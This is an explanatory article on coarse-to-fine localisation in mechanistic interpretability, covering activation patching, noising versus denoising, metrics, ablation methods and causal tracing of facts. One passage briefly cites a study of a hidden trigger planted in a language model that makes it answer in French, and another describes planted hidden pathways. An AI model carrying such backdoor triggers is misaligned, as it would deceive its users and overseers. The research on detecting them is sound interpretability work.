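# Coarse-to-fine localisation in mechanistic interpretability: from residual-stream patching to heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

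## The parts of a transformer and the idea of working from large units to small ones

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines and alters the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Work on language models often begins by asking which internal parts account for a behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A common way to find these parts is coarse-to-fine localisation, in which researchers intervene on large pieces of the model first, find the few that matter for the behaviour, then repeat the experiment on the smaller pieces inside them.

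Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability of coming next.

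### The residual stream

Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds that output to what is already there. Write r(l) for the vector at one token position after layer l. Then

r(l) = r(l−1) + attention output(l) + MLP output(l)

The attention block takes r(l−1) as input, and the MLP block takes the sum of r(l−1) and the attention output. The starting value r(0) is the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token before any layer runs.

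*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It treats the stream as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing itself and every layer affects later ones through what it adds. What layer 3 adds is still there in layer 20 unless a block in between has cancelled it, so two blocks can interact directly even when many layers separate them.

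After layer 12, the residual-stream vector at one position is the sum of 25 terms: the embedding, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. Replacing that vector replaces all 25 terms at once. If the model's answer changes, the information that mattered was passing through that position at that depth, but an intervention this large doesn't show which of the terms supplied it.

### Heads, MLP blocks and neurons

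An attention block divides into heads, which run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues show that the block's output is simply the sum of what its heads produce separately. For a single head, the output at position i is

h(i) = Σ_j A(i,j) · W_O W_V x(j)

Here x(j) is the stream vector at position j, W_V and W_O are learned matrices, and A(i,j) is a weight that sets how much position j contributes to position i. Heads therefore move information between tokens. An MLP block works on each position separately, so information about the Colosseum must pass through at least one head to affect the prediction at the final word "in".

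Inside the MLP block, one matrix expands the stream vector into a longer hidden vector, a nonlinear function transforms that vector, and a second matrix (the down-projection) maps the result back to the stream's size. Each number in the hidden vector after the nonlinearity is a neuron. A neuron contributes a fixed vector multiplied by that number, and the block's output is the sum of these contributions. From here on, "component" means an attention head or a whole MLP block.

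Every vector in the model has coordinates, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to place neurons at the MLP's nonlinearity. One could rotate a space such as the residual stream, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically with different coordinates, so no individual coordinate of the stream is special. The nonlinearity breaks that symmetry, which gives some reason to treat the individual coordinates there as units. Usage varies, though. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that researchers intervene on, calls any single coordinate of an activation vector a neuron and uses "component" mainly for neurons and heads.

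The equations so far leave out normalisation, which rescales vectors between steps. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also omits it and notes that high-level analyses often do. The omission can matter because some models rescale each block's output before adding it to the stream, which makes a head's contribution depend partly on the size of the other heads' outputs in that block.

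A neuron can respond to unrelated things, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. This explanation treats each feature, meaning a property the network keeps track of, as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for many more at nearly right angles. If most features are absent most of the time, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two and tolerated the overlap. A neuron in such a network responds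 to every feature whose direction partly aligns with it. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision-model neurons that fire on both "poetry" and "dice", but it distinguishes such mixed neurons from superposition, because a network with enough dimensions for all its features could still store them along directions that do not line up with its neurons. The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "very unclear" how far the result carries over to large models.

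Learned features are meant to fix this mismatch between neurons and meanings. The researcher trains a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that contains many more directions than the vector has dimensions. Zhang and colleagues describe the hope that each direction will stand for one thing where a neuron stood for several. However, Mueller and colleagues point out that the numbers defining these directions are not part of the original model. Unlike a head or a neuron, then, a learned feature is a hypothesis about the model, and it includes any errors introduced by training the second network.

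### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

To find out whether a unit matters, researchers change it and watch the output. The simplest change is ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to an average value. That is a blunt tool, because one activation may carry the language of the sentence, the topic and the landmark all at once, and zeroing it removes everything together. Activation patching copies in the value that the same activation took on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Three runs of the model are enough for one measurement:

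1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and store its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" without interfering, and record the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the stored Louvre value. Let everything after that point compute as usual, and record the same two logits.

Some invented numbers make the measurement concrete. Say that "Rome" leads "Paris" by 5 in the untouched Colosseum run and trails by 4 in the Louvre run. If "Rome" leads by only 1 after the patch, the swap has moved the logit difference by 4 points out of a possible 9. Mueller and colleagues write this quantity, the indirect effect, as

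IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is the chosen measure (here the lead of "Rome"), x is the prompt, z is the unit under test, z₁ is the value it takes naturally, and do(z = z₂) means that the researcher has forced it to another value. In the example the effect is 5 − 1 = 4. The researcher then repeats the third run for every unit of interest, for instance the output of each MLP block in turn.

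The choice of prompts largely determines what patching tests. Both sentences are in English and both place a landmark, so swapping an activation that carries only those facts changes little, and patching mainly detects activations that differ between the two landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda test for other information by changing the pair. Patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests where the model represents the language of the prompt, and a pair that ends in "the city of" and "the country of" tests which attribute of the Colosseum it retrieves. The direction of patching also matters. If the Colosseum prompt is the clean one, copying Louvre activations into its run is noising. Copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run is denoising, which measures something different.

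A patch also changes the input of everything downstream. In the extreme case, if a researcher overwrites the residual stream at every position after some layer, the remaining layers finish the Louvre prompt and output "Paris", and the researcher learns nothing. Patching the stream is informative only when the researcher restricts it, typically to one layer and one position at a time.

Vig and colleagues did much to popularise this kind of experiment in 2020. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying cause and effect, to score individual neurons and attention heads for their role in gender bias in language models.

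### How many units there are

Gemma 2 2B is a small open model from Google DeepMind. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) lists 26 layers with eight attention heads each, for a total of 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, or 234 components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports 239,616 MLP neurons, or 9,216 per layer. The Gemma Team's table gives the MLP width as 18,432, probably because this type of MLP has two input matrices and the table counts both. One public set of SAEs for the model adds 425,984 candidate units.

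The right-hand column below gives the number of distinct pairs among n units, n(n−1)/2, which is an upper limit on the connections a researcher might have to consider.

| Unit in Gemma 2 2B | Number | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream vector after a layer | 26 | 325 |
| Component (head or MLP block) | 234 | 27,261 |
| MLP neuron | 239,616 | about 28.7 billion |
| SAE feature (16,384 per layer) | 425,984 | about 90.7 billion |

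Some pairs cannot connect, because heads in the same layer run in parallel, as do neurons in the same MLP block. Excluding these leaves 26,533 pairs of components and about 27.6 billion pairs of neurons, only slightly fewer than before. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units, so a thousandfold increase in units means roughly a millionfold increase in pairs.

These counts limit what can be tested in practice. Suppose a machine does ten patched runs a second on one prompt pair, with each patch covering all token positions. Testing the 234 components would take under half a minute, and testing the connections between them would take about 45 minutes. Testing the neurons would take a little under seven hours, and testing the connections between them would take about 87 years. Testing each token position separately multiplies all these times, as does using more prompt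 pairs. Testing groups of units takes even longer. Mueller and colleagues note that n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets, so an exhaustive search over sets is infeasible even for a single layer.

### From large units to small

Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb is to start with low-granularity patching, such as patching the residual stream, then increase the granularity, and finally use path patching to test which components interact. Path patching confines the effect of a patch to one chosen later unit, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream. For large models, they suggest speeding up the process with approximations such as attribution patching, which estimates many patching effects from gradients.

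Working from large units to small ones reduces the number of units to test in Gemma 2 2B. If a sweep over the residual stream showed the effect at the final position building up between layers 11 and 14, the researcher could next test the 36 components in those four layers instead of all 234 in the model. If one MLP block among them stood out, there would be 9,216 neurons to test instead of 239,616, and the researcher would already have some idea of what the block contributes. However, mistakes at one stage carry over to the next. A unit outside the chosen layers, or one whose effect another unit masks, is never tested individually.

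The survey by Mueller and colleagues reaches much the same order by a more theoretical route. They call the units mediators, since each one stands between the input and the output in a causal chain, and they see the main trade-off as between granularity and number. There are few full layers, so even a slow method can test them all, which makes them a natural starting point when a researcher has no idea where a computation happens. But each layer carries many features and plays many causal roles, so Mueller and colleagues see little explanatory power in layers themselves. Heads are still few enough to list, though each one outputs a vector that may serve several purposes. Neurons are single numbers that researchers can test one by one, but many of them respond to unrelated inputs. Directions that do not line up with neurons may match concepts better, but there are infinitely many of them,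 so researchers cannot search them all and must learn candidates from data, which risks artefacts.

Li and Subramani give a reason to doubt that the evidence gets better as the units in that list get smaller. They extracted circuits, sets of units proposed as responsible for a behaviour, for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The component circuits were largely the same across examples of a task, but with one of the two search methods, knocking out a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than knocking out another task's circuit. The neuron circuits were far more specific to their task, but only a small fraction of their neurons recurred across examples. In a preliminary check on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

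## Choosing the prompts, the direction of patching and the measure

Before patching, a researcher has to choose a corrupted prompt, a direction in which to copy activations, and a measure of the output. At every granularity, changing any of these choices can change which units look important.

### What the corrupted prompt tests

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice of prompt with "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and many patching studies of small models use it. The middle column below lists the three names in the order they appear.

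| Change to the prompt | Names | What patching then traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | John, Mary, John | |
| Put a new name in place of an old one | John, Alice, John | Where the model represents the names |
| Make the other person the giver | John, Mary, Mary | The identity and the position of the receiver |
| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The identity of the receiver, but not the position |
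| Remove the repetition | John, Mary, Alice | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Change every name | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components the task relies on |

A head's output might amount to "the answer is the second name". If the researcher exchanges the names throughout the prompt, the right answer is still the second name, so the head's output stays the same and patching it has no effect. If Mary becomes the giver instead, the right answer is the first name, and patching the head does have an effect. A null result on one pair of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a unit plays no part in the task.

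*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states more strongly that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". In the letter-counting experiments in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for example, the clean prompt asks for the number of a's in "apple". One corruption changes the word to "ada" and the other changes the letter to "p". Both change the right answer from one to two, but patching traces the word in the first case and the letter in the second. Results from different corruptions are therefore hard to compare, and the benchmark behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes the corrupted version of every input in advance.

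A corruption used to find units has to change the answer, because patching traces the resulting change in behaviour. A paraphrase keeps the answer the same, so it is unsuitable for this step, but it is useful later for testing whether a circuit still works when the prompt is superficially reworded. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, separates the two kinds of corruption and warns users who mix them up.

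Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration, because altering one property at a time helps to identify what each component tracks. Confirming a finished circuit requires wide changes. The researcher corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. If the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones only in who gives the milk, a component that tracks the position of the names may have the same value in both, and corrupting it would then have no effect. The circuit would pass the test even if it had left that component out. The prompts therefore have to vary every property that the circuit is supposed to handle.

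### Denoising, noising and logic gates

Denoising tests which patches restore the right answer in the corrupted run, and noising tests which patches break the behaviour in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these are not the same experiment run backwards, using a hypothetical circuit of three components, A, B and C, in which only C connects to the output. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

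Suppose C is on only when A and B are both on (an AND gate). Denoising A turns A on in the corrupted run, but C stays off because B is still off. Noising A in the clean run turns C off and breaks the behaviour. If instead C is on when either input is on (an OR gate), denoising A is enough to turn C on, but noising A has no effect on C because B is still on.

| Component patched | AND gate, denoising | AND gate, noising | OR gate, denoising | OR gate, noising |
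|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | No effect | Breaks the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | No effect |
| C | Restores the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |

Denoising alone misses both inputs of the AND gate, and noising alone misses both inputs of the OR gate. Ordinary network parts can form such gates. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, acts as an OR gate because it equals 1 whenever either input is 1. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this formula and reports that none of the three search methods it tests identifies both inputs of an OR gate in a toy transformer. In real models, backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave much like OR gates.

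Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, in which the inputs sum. Either direction of patching detects both inputs of a sum, so running both directions sorts the connections. Those that only noising detects belong to AND gates, those that only denoising detects belong to OR gates, and those that both detect are additive. When they applied this to language models, the OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while the AND gates often joined paths with different functions, all of them necessary. The two directions need comparable cut-offs, because if one is stricter, some additive connections are mislabelled as AND or OR.

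Heimersheim and Nanda's second example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. A head in layer 0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words.

Noising shows that the embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary, whereas denoising detects only the neuron. Restoring the head's output puts "Nobel" in the right place, but the other word is still random, so the neuron doesn't fire. Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already reflects the outputs of the earlier components. A successful denoising patch late in the model can therefore hide the components before it, and the neuron's success doesn't mean that it could produce its clean value from the corrupted inputs.

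A narrower corruption that replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace" changes this result. Restoring the head is then enough to bring "Prize" back, because the other half of the combination was never missing. Denoising tends to detect too little and noising too much, and narrow prompts generally help with both problems by making denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in an otherwise corrupted run, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour in an otherwise clean one. An activation can pass one test and fail the other, since an input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, and an input to an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary.

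### Three measures that can disagree

So far a patch has either worked or not, but real effects come in degrees. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compare three measures of a denoising patch. Write r for the right answer, r′ for the answer to the corrupted prompt, and cl, * and pt for the clean, corrupted and patched runs. With LD = logit(r) − logit(r′), the effects are

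normalised logit difference = (LD_pt − LD_*) / (LD_cl − LD_*)

probability = P_pt(r) − P_*(r)

KL divergence = D(P_cl ‖ P_*) − D(P_cl ‖ P_pt)

The normalised logit difference is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean value. In the last line, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary. It measures how far one output distribution is from another. This effect is positive when the patch brings the output closer to the clean run.

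In an invented case where they disagree, the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and every token except "Mary" and "John" has a logit of 0 throughout. One patch transfers some of the information about the names. The other breaks the computation and leaves every token with the same logit.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Normalised logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence from clean run |
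|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.940 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0.017 | 3.69 |
| Informative patch | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.428 | 0.63 |
| Destructive patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.35 |

Both patches restore half of the behaviour as measured by logit difference. The other two measures distinguish them, because after the destructive patch "Mary" is even less likely than in the corrupted run and the whole output is further from the clean run's. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so any patch that damages the model indiscriminately will lower the wrong answer's logit and raise the logit difference. They advise looking at the two logits separately.

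They still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and apart from the effect of normalisation, each addition changes the logit difference by a fixed amount. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, such as one that only predicts that some name comes next.

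Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. Earlier work had shown that head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10) in GPT-2 small hurts performance on the name task, but Zhang and Nanda missed it when they measured probability. In their corrupted runs the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. They did detect it with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

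Other measures have different weaknesses. Log-probability, which Li and Subramani used for the circuits described above, hardly rises once the right answer is the top prediction. Accuracy changes only when a patch pushes the answer past a threshold, so it can attribute the whole effect to one of many contributors. KL divergence captures any change from the clean output, including changes unrelated to the task. Since running the model takes most of the compute, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures for every patch.

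### Gaussian noise against token replacement

In their main experiments, Zhang and Nanda test how much the method of corruption matters. One method, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, so it needs no second prompt. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The other method replaces the key tokens with the same number of related tokens, as in the examples so far.

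For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and ran them through GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the subject, either by adding noise to its embeddings or by replacing it with the subject of the paired prompt, and then restored the MLP outputs at its last token, several neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which matched Meng and colleagues' claim that the model recalls facts in its early-middle MLP layers. With token replacement, that peak hardly stood out. Across the window sizes and measures they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

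Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that noise exaggerates the peaks. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. The height of a peak therefore depends partly on the corruption method, so a researcher can't read it as a layer's share of the computation.

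For the name task, they used 500 prompts and GPT-2 small, in which Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit for this task by other means. They corrupted the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise, and patched one head at a time. With the logit difference as the measure, both methods detected the same seven heads, and noise also detected an eighth. With probability as the measure, noise missed two helpful heads that replacement had detected, and it marked head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests that this head helps.

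More seriously, every combination of corruption and measure missed at least two of the circuit's three name-mover heads, which copy the receiver's name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda left the second "John" alone and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, five of the six combinations detected all three name movers. But none detected the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do and which the earlier corruption had picked up, so neither corruption recovered the whole circuit. Changing the repeated name traces how the model works out which person is the receiver, while changing the first two names traces how it copies the receiver's name.

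Zhang and Nanda also examined why noise and token replacement give different results. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After token replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names exchanged. After noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When they restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, the normalised logit difference rose to 1.04 under token replacement but only to 0.49 under noise. Noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and their experiments cover only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

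They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists, but some work still uses noise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a hidden trigger that makes a model answer in French, and corrupts the trigger by replacing its embeddings with noise.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Some behaviours have no obvious matched prompt, and researchers then fall back on ablation. Besides zero and the average over a dataset, the replacement can be the value from another prompt drawn at random from the same task, which makes it resample ablation. (The term is slippery, since Heimersheim and Nanda use it for noising with a matched prompt.)

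*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which replacing a component's output with zero, its mean or a random sample can hurt the model. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state that never came up in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the component's information mattered. To estimate the share of each, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Like the other three replacements, this constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing.

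On the name task in GPT-2 small, for the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. By this reckoning, at least two thirds of the damage these three methods measure for a typical component comes from the replacement value. The best constant did 89 per cent as much damage as matched prompts, so they added much less. Zero ablation's ranking of the components had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation.

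Matched prompts also have a weakness, because the replacement still depends on the original sentence and may contain useful information. A small effect can then mean that the patch left that information in place.

The choice between zero and mean ablation also affects how large a circuit looks. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so disruptive that the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance. A circuit found with zero ablation may be larger than one found with mean ablation even if the model does the same thing in both cases.

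### Activations the model would never produce

Spoofing is one form of a wider problem that also affects patching with real activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short geometric proof in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations for some class of inputs are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of the activation at the right edge, (r, 0), into the activation at the top, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same thing happens with every convex shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

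Finer-grained patching, such as swapping a few neurons, can create a vector that no prompt would produce. When a researcher swaps the whole vector at one position, the new vector is one that the model produced on some prompt, although the activations around it come from a different prompt.

Grant and colleagues then measured the shift for three methods in Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added the average difference between two conditions to an activation, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapped values along directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a change of coordinates so that a few of the new coordinates carry one chosen variable. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

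Such a shift can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the directions it lies in. It is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their toy network, three hidden units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is zero on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input raises the score from 0 to 0.5, but all of the increase comes from the third unit, which the network never uses to recognise class A. The intervention therefore seems to have found what makes an input class A when it has not. An altered activation can also look safe in one context and change the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues advise testing interventions in several contexts.

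Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for learned interventions such as DAS. For each intervention, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of variable values, and during training they penalise the resulting activations for being far from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty used by itself cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions carried over better to classes they had not been trained on. But the penalty shrinks harmless and harmful shifts alike, and a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues say they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

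Researchers who rely on plain patching can at least check how far they have moved the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares its interventions on a Gemma 3 model with the natural variation between prompts and with the same interventions one token later. The activations shifted about as much at both positions, but only one position's interventions had the expected effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a hidden pathway at the position that worked is still possible.

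An intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether it relies on a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they knew which interventions succeeded only because of a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these interventions, which tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

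In their own test, Liu and Chen force neurons further downstream back into the range they have on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. In the unmodified models, none of the successful patches of a whole residual-stream vector depended on out-of-range neurons by this test, and for the other standard interventions the share was at most 0.8 per cent. The exception was a version of DAS that they had barred from using the most obvious directions. When they excluded only a few directions, about 30 per cent of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. These figures are only partly reassuring for ordinary patching, because the test can miss unnatural combinations of neuron values that are each within the normal range. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6 per cent of false successes of this kind, compared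 with 80 to 94 per cent of those in which the pathway drove neurons out of range.

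## Patching the residual stream: what a map of layers and positions shows

Researchers who use patching to study a new behaviour usually start with a sweep over the residual stream. They take a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, copy the stream vector at one position after one layer from the clean run into the corrupted run, and record the share of the logit difference this restores. They repeat this for every layer and position and plot the results as a grid. In Gemma 2 2B, a ten-token prompt needs 260 patched runs, which would take 26 seconds at the ten runs a second assumed earlier.

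The invented numbers below show what such a map might look like for the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in", if each landmark's name were a single token.

| Vector restored | "The" | "Colosseum" | "is" | "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| After layer 12 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| After layer 16 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
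| After layer 20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| After layer 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The design of the experiment fixes some of these values in advance. The column for "The" is zero because a token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the vectors at "The" are identical in both runs. Restoring the embedding of "Colosseum" gives exactly 1 because the landmark is the only difference between the prompts, so the patch recreates the clean prompt. In the bottom row, only the last position affects the output, so it gets 1 and every other position gets 0.

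The new information is between layers 12 and 20, where the effect moves from "Colosseum" to "in". After layer 20, restoring the landmark's own vector hardly matters, so the later positions must already have received nearly everything they will use from it. Since only attention heads move information between positions, one or more heads in layers 13 to 20 must have moved it. If the effect had paused at "is", that column would have had high values for a few layers.

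### Why the map finds regions and not units

A single patched vector can hide the separate contributions of several components. In another invented example, two heads and an MLP block write to the final position. They contribute +2.0, +1.5 and −0.5 to a logit difference of 3.0 in the clean run, and nothing in the corrupted run.

| What the researcher restores | Logit difference | Share restored |
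|---|---|---|
| Head A only | 2.0 | 67% |
| Head B only | 1.5 | 50% |
| MLP block C only | −0.5 | −17% |
| The whole vector after all three have written | 3.0 | 100% |
| The whole vector in a model with a single writer that contributes 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |

The last two rows are the same, so the sweep can't distinguish three writers from one or show that block C works against the answer.

Comparing successive layers isolates each component's contribution only in some cases. If head A, head B and block C write in three different layers and none reads another's output, the share restored at the final position goes from 67 per cent to 117 per cent and then to 100 per cent, and each step matches one writer. If block C instead writes its −0.5 in response to what head A wrote, restoring the vector just after head A also triggers block C. The map then starts at 50 per cent, rises to 100 per cent after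 head B and stays there, so no step corresponds to block C and head A looks weaker than it is.

A high value also doesn't show what the model is doing at that place. In the Colosseum map, the landmark's embedding scores 1.00 before any layer has run, though that vector may contain nothing about Rome. The score means only that the rest of the model can produce "Rome" from this vector. After layer 12 the value is still 0.90. By then the MLP blocks at that position may have retrieved the city from their weights, or the residual stream may just have carried the landmark's name forward. Similarly, the heads at "in" may have copied the city, or they may have copied the landmark's name and left later blocks to work out the city. Restoring the input to a computation also restores its result, so the map may not show work that the model does within one position.

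### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called this method causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the best-known study of this kind. They used 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). They corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise, restored clean activations one place at a time, and measured the probability of the right answer. The noise reduced the average probability from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

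| Clean activations restored | Where | Average gain in points | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream vector | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs in ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs in ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

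Patching had an unexpectedly strong effect at an early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, well before the end of the prompt. The strong effects at the last token of the prompt were expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

To find out what happens at the early site, Meng and colleagues restored a clean stream vector there while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, whereas vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between low and high layers. So a low-layer vector matters mainly because the MLP blocks above it process it, and by the higher layers the stream already contains their output. This experiment is much better evidence of computation than the map alone, because it blocks one specific route.

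From these results they proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it. These outputs add up in the stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well.

Individual sentences vary considerably around these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last one, and for Madame de Montesson's place of death it seemed to be "Madame". When Meng and colleagues looked for the best ten-layer run of MLP outputs in each sentence separately, restoring it raised the probability to 23.6 per cent on average, close to the clean value. In most sentences, then, restoring some run of MLP layers recovers nearly all of the clean probability, but the location of that run varies.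 The traces for GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX were similar to those for GPT-2 XL, except that attention in the first few layers mattered more.

How much the subject's last token stands out also depends on the measure. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL and compared the summed effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing tokens, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect on logit difference.

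### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues used ten-layer windows because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block generally had a negligible effect, which they took as a sign that the decisive information builds up over many layers. A peak "at layer 17" therefore refers to a window centred on layer 17. Its effect isn't directly comparable with that of restoring a single stream vector, which already contains everything the lower layers wrote.

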